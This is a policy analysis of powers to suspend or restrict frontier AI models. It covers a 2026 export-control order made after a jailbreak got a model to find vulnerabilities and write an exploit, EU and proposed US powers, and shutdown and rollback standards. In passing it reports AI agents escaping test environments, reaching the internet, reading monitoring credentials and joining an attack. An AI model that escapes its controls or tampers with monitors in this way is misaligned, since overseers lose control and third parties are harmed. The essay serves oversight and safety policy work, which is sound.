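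Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

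Outside experts largely supported the company. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A White House official also said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. Anthropic's account is more specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could test it by trying the same prompts on the other models. The government may have had more alarming evidence that it could not disclose. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July only that the order rested on an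 evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required.

The legal basis is uncertain too. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein (2026) says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He finds the legal authority for it plausible on its face.

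The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A user who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's parameters or source code, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument, but the government withdrew the order a week later.

### The terms of return

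The government eased its controls on the models in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three Anthropic commitments recorded in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define a breach or offer notice, a hearing or an appeal before a new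 order.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter wrongly blocks more ordinary coding and debugging requests than before. The company also promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government testing.

### How well prepared Anthropic was

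Public access ended less than five hours after the letter, and Anthropic was still talking to officials for part of that time. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers had a fallback, although a product built around Fable might not have worked as well with an older model.

It seems harsh to call the missing nationality check a failure to prepare, because nobody had ever ordered an AI company to sort its users by citizenship, and checking the passports of hundreds of millions of people would have been expensive and intrusive. Anthropic already had a list of trusted organisations for Mythos. Lutnick's partial reopening on 26 June relied on such a list and covered the listed organisations' foreign employees. If his first order had done the same, Anthropic could probably have kept Mythos running for many of its partners. Officials can write narrower orders when they know which tools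 a developer has, which is a good reason to have developers file a list of their available corrections in advance.

Anthropic was less ready for the jailbreak. The new filter took up to 18 days to build, test and agree on with the government. In the meantime, Anthropic might have been able to send all requests about software vulnerabilities to Opus 4.8, as it already did with biology questions. This would have frustrated many legitimate users, but far fewer than the complete shutdown did. A developer could prepare and rehearse a crude temporary filter like this before any particular flaw appears. It is impossible to know whether officials would have accepted one on 12 June.

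The order prompted preparation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would consider how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have been useful in June, when the two sides could not agree on how serious the jailbreak was.

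Developers had an incentive to prepare for a repeat of the last order, but nationality checks would do little against most of the dangers that call for a correction, such as an agent that escapes its controls. No one outside the government knows whether the shutdown prevented an attack. Anthropic obeyed at once, under threat of criminal penalties, so the case offers little evidence about what would happen with a developer that contests an order in court or cannot find all the copies of its model.

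### Earlier corrections under regulatory pressure

Regulators have obtained narrower corrections before. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy, citing privacy violations and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there but left it running almost everywhere else. It restored the service about a month later, after adding clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

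In January 2026, users were producing sexualised images of real people with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Under pressure from several governments, X first limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X that month, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

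Both companies could act narrowly because they could observe what they needed to restrict. OpenAI could estimate where a user was, X could restrict one function, and neither had to find out a user's citizenship. But neither regulator was worried about a catastrophe. A country-wide block is a poor defence against a dangerous model because attackers can disguise their location.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

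European officials have an explicit power to have a model restricted or withdrawn. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text of the provision, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties of model providers, such as technical documentation;
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
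- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The third item has no condition of its own, so on a literal reading the Commission could ask for a withdrawal without first evaluating the model, as long as this was necessary and appropriate. A court might still expect an evaluation, because it would be odd to require one for a mild safeguard but not for a full recall. The first item leaves out Article 55, which sets out the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. If a provider neglected those duties, the Commission would have to rely on the second or third item.

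Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Before making the request, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's return in June was a similar bargain, but in Europe the commitments would appear in a formal decision, and the Commission could reopen its case if the provider broke them.

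The dialogue suits a danger that develops over weeks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds a faster route for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the AI Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning evidence that points to a breach on first examination.

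This route could be very fast, but officials cannot use it if the provider has obeyed the law and its model turns out to be dangerous anyway. Article 55 narrows this gap by imposing broad duties. Officials could argue that a provider whose model helps novices make a pathogen has probably failed to assess and reduce the risk properly.

The regulation's protections for companies apply mainly to fines. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the Commission's file. The provision on interim measures gives no comparable right to respond first and sets no maximum duration for them. The trade association CCIA Europe had asked for stronger procedural fairness and rights of defence in its response to the draft, *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). A provider can still challenge a binding decision in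 the EU courts, but the challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned the security of models, independent testing and the monitoring of models already in use. In September a Commission spokesman warned that models could be restricted, withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). He added that it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control.

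The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in early November about agents that had escaped their test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow.

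Three months into enforcement, the Commission was still asking questions and had announced no request to restrict a model. This is unsurprising for a new regulator, and the incidents it asked about happened during testing and internal work, where a market withdrawal would achieve little. Any power to give emergency orders is also limited in practice, because officials cannot order a correction for an incident they have not heard about, and Virkkunen said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

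### Anthropic's draft bill

After the June order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 16 October, after Politico had obtained the draft of a bill, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the bill among US lawmakers, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

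Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could stop a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own authority, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

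Registered evaluators would assess developers and their models periodically, and would have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent danger they found. The bill would also replace some state rules, including those on incident reports. This is in tension with Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law.

Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the draft allows officials to act before anyone is hurt. But it would have ruled out the June order. Lutnick would have had to persuade a judge that a jailbreak posed an imminent danger of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, while Anthropic pointed to older models that could do the same thing. Anthropic wrote the draft after losing its two best products for almost three weeks, so it isn't surprising that the bill would make such orders very difficult to obtain.

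Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills rely on the word "imminent", which could delay action against grave dangers. If a model gives novices working instructions for a pathogen, nobody can say when or whether an attack will come. A judge who reads "imminent" literally might refuse to suspend the model until there was evidence of a particular plot.

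### How the powers compare

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence needed | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter (used in June 2026) | Risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain the model | Commerce Secretary | The department's own assessment, which it need not publish | Immediate | None offered in the letters, though lawsuits are possible |
| EU request under Article 93 | A breach of general duties, a systemic risk, or simply that the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | An evaluation if the request is to reduce a systemic risk | No deadline, and an optional dialogue first | EU courts |
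| EU interim measure | Urgent risk of serious damage | European Commission | First signs of a breach of the AI Act | Before formal proceedings open | EU courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A listed incident has already happened | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | A determination that the incident happened | Immediate once ordered, but the developer has 15 days to report | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
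| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | Imminent danger of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Enough to convince the judge | Depends on the court | Presumably the ordinary federal appeals process |

The differences matter most when a developer finds a serious danger that has not yet caused harm, such as the pathogen instructions. Commerce could probably send an export control letter the same day, but the letter would be aimed at foreigners, and an American terrorist would be just as dangerous. The Commission could order an interim measure if it saw signs of a breach. The Homeland Security Secretary would have to wait for a listed incident. Under Anthropic's draft, the outcome would depend on how a judge read "imminent".

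### Speed against the risk of abuse

The best argument for letting an official act alone is that a government can lift a mistaken suspension after a few days, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. Officials may also have secret intelligence that they can't show the company, and a developer with a profitable new product has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. In June, the government's requests for a voluntary withdrawal failed, but it still had the model offline about a day after Amazon's warning.

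The critics' best argument is that nobody outside the government could tell whether the order was justified. The administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

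On the last point, an official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Singling out the strongest model does not prove that the government held a grudge. But Commerce had published no criteria beforehand, so the order would have looked the same whether it was made in good faith or out of spite.

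An unchecked power also influences companies that never receive an order. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the matter told Axios. Kessler told Congress that developers now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow its voluntary process for sharing models before release. According to Spencer Fane, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request. Such pressure might improve safety, but an administration could also use it to make a company drop a lawsuit or change what its model says about the president.

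Fear that officials will order a model shut down could also make its developer less willing to tell them about weaknesses in its safeguards. Companies would also have a reason to exaggerate the flaws they find in rivals' products.

Four House members, including the lead sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, sent Lutnick questions that would be a reasonable test of any order. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the restriction. An official could answer them in a few pages. Congress could require written answers with every order and let officials show the classified parts only to a judge.

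Requiring a judge's approval first, as Anthropic proposes, protects companies best but takes time. The delay can be short, because US federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in urgent cases. Still, officials would have to make a case that a judge without technical training could follow.

A rough calculation helps show when officials should order a shutdown before a court rules. Suppose a full shutdown costs the developer and its customers $30m a day, and the court needs three days to decide. Acting immediately would then cost $90m. If an attack would do $10bn of damage and the shutdown would reliably prevent it, acting first is worthwhile when the chance of an attack in those three days exceeds 0.9%. An 18-day shutdown would cost $540m, so the chance of an attack over those 18 days would have to be at least 5.4%. Officials should therefore be able to order a shutdown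 of a few days on thin evidence, but should need stronger evidence for one that lasts weeks.

An emergency order that lapses after, say, three days unless a judge extends it would fit this reasoning better than any of the five powers in the table. The official could stop the model on the first day, and the company would get an independent hearing before the order did too much harm. A vindictive official could still cause three days of disruption and try again with a new pretext, so the law would also need to forbid repeat orders on the same evidence.

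If the developer has prepared a way to block only the dangerous requests, at a cost of $3m a day, acting first is worthwhile at a chance of only 0.09%, provided that the narrow block works as well as a shutdown. Officials might then issue more orders, including some bad ones, but each bad order would cost a tenth as much.

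## Standards and tests for a working correction

An official who wants to order a narrow block needs to know whether the developer can carry it out and how long that would take. A technical standard could settle both points before an emergency by defining each correction and a test for it. But publishing a standard does not oblige developers to follow it, and their record on voluntary promises is mixed. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that eight of them did not.

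### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A legislature can give a standard legal force by citing it in a statute. If a statute required every developer to pass a named shutdown test, a developer that failed the test would be breaking the law. Legislators then have to choose between citing one edition, which may soon be out of date, and citing whatever edition is current, which lets the standards body change the law without a legislative vote. The choice matters for AI because NIST is already revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*, which it released in January 2023.

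Some laws tie developers to standards more loosely. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A developer that commits to a particular standard in its framework has to follow it, but it could instead describe using one very loosely. Under a law Texas passed in 2025, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. The shutdown standards in the AI Kill Switch Act would be voluntary unless the Secretary of Homeland Security copied them into the binding rule.

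In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity: officials treat it as meeting the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to each one in the EU's Official Journal. A company may use another method, but must then persuade officials that the method is good enough. Developers of models with systemic risk can rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard covers their duties.

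Customers can write a standard into a contract. Suppose a hospital group buys access to a model on condition that the developer can return it to the previous version within four hours and tests this twice a year. If the developer fails, it has broken the contract, even if no legislature has acted. A government that buys AI for many agencies could demand the same on a much larger scale. But buyers mainly protect themselves, so the hospital group has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops strangers from designing pathogens than to insist on a fallback.

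US courts generally accept a recognised standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but a company that follows a standard or common industry practice can still lose. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers might therefore be unable to defend their inaction by showing that their rivals were just as unprepared.

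A standard can have this effect while it is still a draft. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that a preliminary NIST draft could become "a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies, and plaintiffs".

Lawsuits also change the incentive to prepare. In the earlier example, the developer bore 10% of the harm from an incident and would prepare only if its share exceeded 20%. A published test would raise the developer's share by making it easier for victims to prove that the developer had been careless. The test would not help with harm that is too large for the company to pay for.

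### What NIST recommends

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the list of recommended outcomes at the centre of its framework, covers most of the right subjects. Organisations should have mechanisms for deactivating a system that departs from its intended use, and staff should understand who is responsible for using them. Organisations should also have procedures for recovering from a previously unknown risk, and their monitoring plans should cover incident response and decommissioning. NIST also wants safety metrics to reflect "response times for AI system failures", but does not suggest what those times should be. It says the actions are not a checklist and organisations may choose the parts that suit them.

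An online playbook gives more practical advice. In NIST's *Manage*, the part on responding to risks, the agency lists situations that may justify deactivation. For example, a risk may exceed what the organisation has decided to tolerate, or monitoring may reveal an impending danger that staff cannot fix in time. NIST recommends that organisations:

- regularly review their backup systems and the thresholds for deactivation;
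- work out how deactivation would affect suppliers and customers;
- preserve evidence for investigators;
- set criteria for returning the system to use.

Each organisation sets its own thresholds. NIST's advice on deactivation includes no maximum time, minimum share of users or drill frequency.

In its 2024 profile for generative AI, NIST adds that a deactivation plan should cover how to tell people about the reasons for deactivation, any workarounds and the removal of their access. It also recommends that organisations give affected people a timeline for repairs and practise their response plans for harmful content. The advice to practise is welcome, but NIST sets no frequency or pass mark. A company could follow all of these recommendations and still not know whether a rollback would take one hour or three days.

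SP 800-61, NIST's guide for organisations of every kind, covers only cybersecurity incidents, and many dangers from AI are not cybersecurity incidents. For example, a released model can give users instructions for making a pathogen without anyone breaking into a computer system. NIST published the current, third revision in April 2025, replacing the 2012 version that O'Brien and colleagues adapted for AI.

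NIST has recognised this gap. More than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of SP 800-61 among the next steps. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term an executive order has told US agencies to use instead of AI.) MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part B would be more useful for deployment corrections, but it is less certain.

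### The October 2026 practices

The most specific US guidance so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. NIST, NSA and CISA published it on 16 October, less than three months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

Developers should expect AI agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They should therefore build mechanisms to quickly block or stop an agent's activity, score incidents by severity and hold drills. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want policies for shutting agents down when unintended activity occurs, when controls fail, or when monitors stop working or are tampered with. Before restarting agents, staff should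 check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work.

Treating a broken monitor as a trigger is sensible because a developer that cannot see what its agents are doing cannot know whether they are safe, and it should not wait for evidence of harm before it acts. The check before a restart addresses a failure that occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents reached the public internet again the day after the company resumed its tests.

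But the agencies wrote the practices mainly for training and evaluation, though they say companies deploying such agents may use them too. They define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction from its operator or an attacker. A chatbot that answers a user's question about poisons would probably fall outside this definition because somebody asked for the answer. The practices are therefore more useful for an agent that escapes its controls than for a released model that people misuse.

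In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The agencies recommend that developers coordinate with affected parties, but developers are free to ignore this, so it would not give Hugging Face or Services Australia a right to be warned.

### International and European standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, including who is responsible for AI, how the organisation assesses risks and how it reviews its own performance. Independent certifiers can check a company against it, which makes it convenient for customers to require in a contract. NIST has matched its recommendation for regular reviews of risk management to the ISO clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, so companies can prepare for both at once.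 But the certifier examines the company's management system, so a developer could be certified without ever having timed a rollback.

ISO/IEC 27035 covers information security incidents, from planning and detection to learning lessons. O'Brien and colleagues recommend it for its emphasis on planning and training. Like SP 800-61, it applies to organisations of all kinds and focuses on security breaches, so a frontier developer would have to adapt it to cases in which the model itself is the danger.

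CEN-CENELEC is writing standards for the EU AI Act and missed the April 2025 deadline set in the Commission's 2023 request. The request concerns "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices. The Act requires that a person overseeing one of these systems can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A good standard for that button would help a hospital stop its own diagnostic software, but a developer whose model runs inside thousands of products has the different problem of withdrawing it from all of them at once.

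A frontier developer that follows NIST's general guidance and both ISO standards would still have to decide for itself:

- how long each kind of correction may take;
- what share of dangerous requests a restriction must stop;
- how to prove that it has found every running copy of a model;
- how often to practise, and what counts as a pass.

### China's emergency guidelines

China plans for AI incidents within its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area that needs monitoring and prevention. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, watching for early signs, response, and rebuilding.

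TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines it issued in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. TC260 also publishes a broader AI Safety Governance Framework with CNCERT, the national emergency response team for computer networks. The non-binding framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

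A common severity scale lets a company and a regulator agree in advance on which response each danger requires. Anthropic and the White House had no such scale in June 2026.

China also enforces a voluntary standard by making it part of the approval process for releasing a model. Under rules from 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Another TC260 document, GB/T 45654-2025, gives detailed criteria for the assessment and requires plans for managing security emergencies. The standard is officially only recommended, but a provider needs to meet it to release its model to the public. The government can therefore check the plans when the company most wants its approval.

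The standard's weakness is its scope. Its 31 risk categories concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A draft from February 2024 had told providers to pay close attention to longer-term risks, such as AI that copies itself or helps make biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks, and to require developers to set danger thresholds and plan safeguards for each one. They accept that these measures would mainly help with the first two phases. For the response phase, they suggest suspending public and internal access to a critically dangerous model, and having computing providers cut off the hardware it needs to spread.

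### Turning "restrict access promptly" into a test

An inspector could not enforce a standard that required developers to "restrict access promptly" when a model becomes dangerous, because the wording is as vague as "appropriate measures". The table below shows a version that an inspector could check, with illustrative figures.

| Element | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Actions | The developer can block an account or group, disable a function or subject, return customers to an earlier version, and withdraw the model |
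| Time limits | After an alert: 15 minutes to block an account, one hour to disable a function or withdraw the model, four hours to return customers to an earlier version |
| Share of access | A restriction stops at least 95% of harmful test requests on every route to the model, and blocks no more than 2% of ordinary requests |
| Evidence | The developer keeps time-stamped logs, a list of running copies, and the test requests with their results for two years |
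| Drills | Staff practise each action every quarter. At least one drill a year is unannounced and outside office hours. They repeat a failed drill within 30 days |

Listing the actions separately prevents a developer from passing with only an off switch. "Every route" includes the company's own app, its programming interface and any partner that runs a copy of the model, because a filter on the app doesn't stop users from sending the same request through a partner.

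The limit on blocking ordinary requests matters because a developer could otherwise stop 95% of harmful requests by blocking nearly everything. Even Anthropic's new filter for Fable blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The standard should measure both the harmful requests a filter misses and the harmless ones it blocks, so that customers and regulators can see the effect of a stricter filter on ordinary use.

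Time limits should depend on the action. A company can block one account almost immediately, while a rollback may require it to start enough copies of the older model to serve everyone. Z.ai's claim that it can roll back worldwide within 12 hours is at least specific enough to test. A standards body could collect similar figures from other developers before setting limits.

### Why detection time belongs in the standard

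The clause in the table has a flaw, because its time limits begin with an alert. A company could pass every drill and still leave a dangerous model running for weeks because nobody noticed the problem. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

exposure = r(t_detect + t_decide + t_execute) + r(1 − c)t_repair

Exposure is the number of harmful outputs that reach users. The model produces r of them an hour until the developer restricts it. The three times in the first bracket are how long the developer takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry out the restriction. The restriction blocks a share c of harmful outputs, and the rest still reach users until the developer repairs the model.

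In an illustrative case, r = 50 harmful outputs per hour. The developer needs six hours to detect the problem, two to decide and one to act. The restriction blocks 95% of harmful outputs, and the repair takes 72 hours. Before the restriction, 50 × 9 = 450 harmful outputs reach users. During the repair, another 50 × 0.05 × 72 = 180 get through, for a total of 630. In the next table, one part of the response changes at a time.

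| Change | Before the restriction | During the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 180 | 630 |
| Decision takes 0.5 hours and execution 0.25 | 337.5 | 180 | 517.5 |
| Detection takes 3 hours | 300 | 180 | 480 |
| Repair takes 36 hours | 450 | 90 | 540 |
| Restriction blocks 99% | 450 | 36 | 486 |
| Restriction blocks only 80% | 450 | 720 | 1,170 |
| Full shutdown (blocks 100%) | 450 | 0 | 450 |

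Cutting decision and execution times to a quarter of what they were prevents 112.5 harmful outputs, while halving detection time alone prevents 150. Each hour before the restriction results in 50 harmful outputs, whatever the staff are doing, and detection takes up most of those hours. If the developer noticed problems within 30 minutes but took six hours to decide, faster decisions would help more.

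A standard should therefore limit the total time from the first harmful output to the restriction, and require the developer to record the three parts separately. The developer can then shorten whichever part is easiest to shorten. If the limit started at the alert, the developer would get no credit for better monitoring and could even benefit from raising the alert later.

OpenAI's incidents also suggest that detection is often the longest delay. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, but OpenAI first tried to stop the tests only hours after that alert. In the Medicare case, the company took 54 days to record the break-in.

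The share of harmful outputs that a restriction blocks can matter even more than how soon it takes effect. If the filter stops only 80% of them, 720 get through during the repair, more than the total in the original case. Each extra percentage point of blocking prevents 36 harmful outputs, about as many as acting 43 minutes sooner. If the repair does take three days, a developer that spends an extra hour improving its filter from 80% to 95% prevents far more harmful outputs than the delay lets through.

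It can also do both in turn. Suppose an automatic filter blocks 80% of harmful outputs as soon as the alert arrives, while staff spend the same three hours choosing and applying the 95% restriction. The total falls from 630 to 300 + 30 + 180 = 510. This is slightly better than rushing the decision, and staff still have two hours to make it.

The formula does not account for attackers learning to get around a filter, so c can fall during a long repair. It also leaves out how severe each harmful output is, and a single working pathogen design could do more damage than thousands of phishing emails. For the worst dangers, a standard should put more weight on blocking the first output automatically. The exposure figure is more informative for harms that build up with volume, such as fraud or malware.

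### Designing the drills

A detection drill has to surprise the people who watch the alerts. Staff from another team could open ordinary-looking accounts and send requests that test the same abilities as a dangerous one, such as a request to design a harmless organism. Timing starts with the first request, and the drill continues until someone has applied the restriction. The logs show how long detection, decision and execution each took.

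At least some drills should include failures, such as the person who normally approves a shutdown being unreachable or the main monitoring tool being unavailable. Losing the monitoring tool is a realistic possibility, since the agents in July read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A company that practises only during working hours, with the whole team present, will learn little about how it would cope at night.

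Passing a test is stronger evidence that a filter works when the test includes more requests. A filter that blocks only 90% of harmful requests has a 12% chance of stopping all of 20 test requests (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), but only about a 0.2% chance of stopping all of 59. To claim with 95% confidence that a filter blocks at least 95% of harmful requests, testers need a perfect score on at least 59 requests, and a claim of at least 99% requires 299. These calculations assume that the test requests are a fair sample of what attackers would try, so testers need to keep inventing new ones.

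Rollbacks are harder to practise because customers are using the model. A developer could move 1% of traffic to the earlier version, starting with customers who have agreed to take part. This would show whether the switch works and whether customers' products break, but not whether the older model can serve everyone, since the company may have given most of its machines to the new one. A separate load test could check that without affecting customers.

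Finding every copy of the model needs a separate exercise, in which one team lists where the model is running and another checks the list against records from the machines. OpenAI at first missed one version of its prototype in July, a gap it would have been much better to discover in a drill.

How often a company should practise its corrections depends on how quickly the tools can stop working. Engineers change these systems constantly, and any change could break a tool without anyone noticing. If a tool breaks at a random moment and the company tests it every 90 days, the fault goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. Software could test the account block every day at almost no cost. A full rollback exercise is expensive, so once a quarter may be reasonable, with an extra exercise after each major release.

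Discussion exercises, in which managers talk through a hypothetical incident, are cheaper. Zhang and colleagues recommend running them regularly and basing them on past incidents and near misses. These exercises are a good way to uncover confusion among executives about who is in charge, but they cannot show that the rollback software works.

### Who writes the standards

NIST drafted its AI framework through public comments, workshops and several published drafts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST also took feedback on the October practices from a task group in its AI consortium. MeriTalk describes the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. So the companies that would have to meet a future standard are helping to shape the guidance that standard would probably build on.

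Developers who help draft a standard have a chance to weaken it. A company that needs six hours for a rollback has a reason to argue for an eight-hour limit. Large developers might also favour elaborate tests that smaller rivals cannot afford. Anyone can comment on a draft, but few charities or victims of past incidents can pay an engineer to attend every meeting.

A weak standard could be worse than none where a law or a court treats compliance as evidence of care, because a developer could gain legal protection by meeting an easy target without taking adequate care. This risk is especially serious under the EU's presumption of conformity, because officials would have to overcome the presumption before they could demand more.

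The usual objection that only the companies know their systems well enough is largely true of the test method but much less true of the pass mark. Company engineers know which logs exist and how a partial rollback works. But how many harmful outputs the public should tolerate while a company decides what to do is a political question, and a regulator could set that limit after the engineers have agreed on how to measure it.

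*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) objects that developers now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each level, as the US government does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The agencies would have to publish the levels within six months.

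Six months would be fast for this kind of work. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to work on AI incident response. The workshop took place in May 2026, the report on it came out in November, and NIST has not yet revised SP 800-61. A frontier developer may release several models in that time. Workshop participants warned that agents can fail faster than people can respond, and NIST wrote in its report that traditional approaches to incidents "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

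Still, standards bodies can move faster when the document is short or the need is urgent. The three US agencies produced the October practices within three months of OpenAI's disclosure, and TC260 finalized its emergency guidelines about nine months after a draft. But both documents are guidance without a pass mark, which makes agreement easier.

Setting limits too early is also risky. A rule designed for chatbots might work badly for autonomous agents, and a poorly chosen time limit could push developers to shut a model down when a slower, narrower correction would do less harm.

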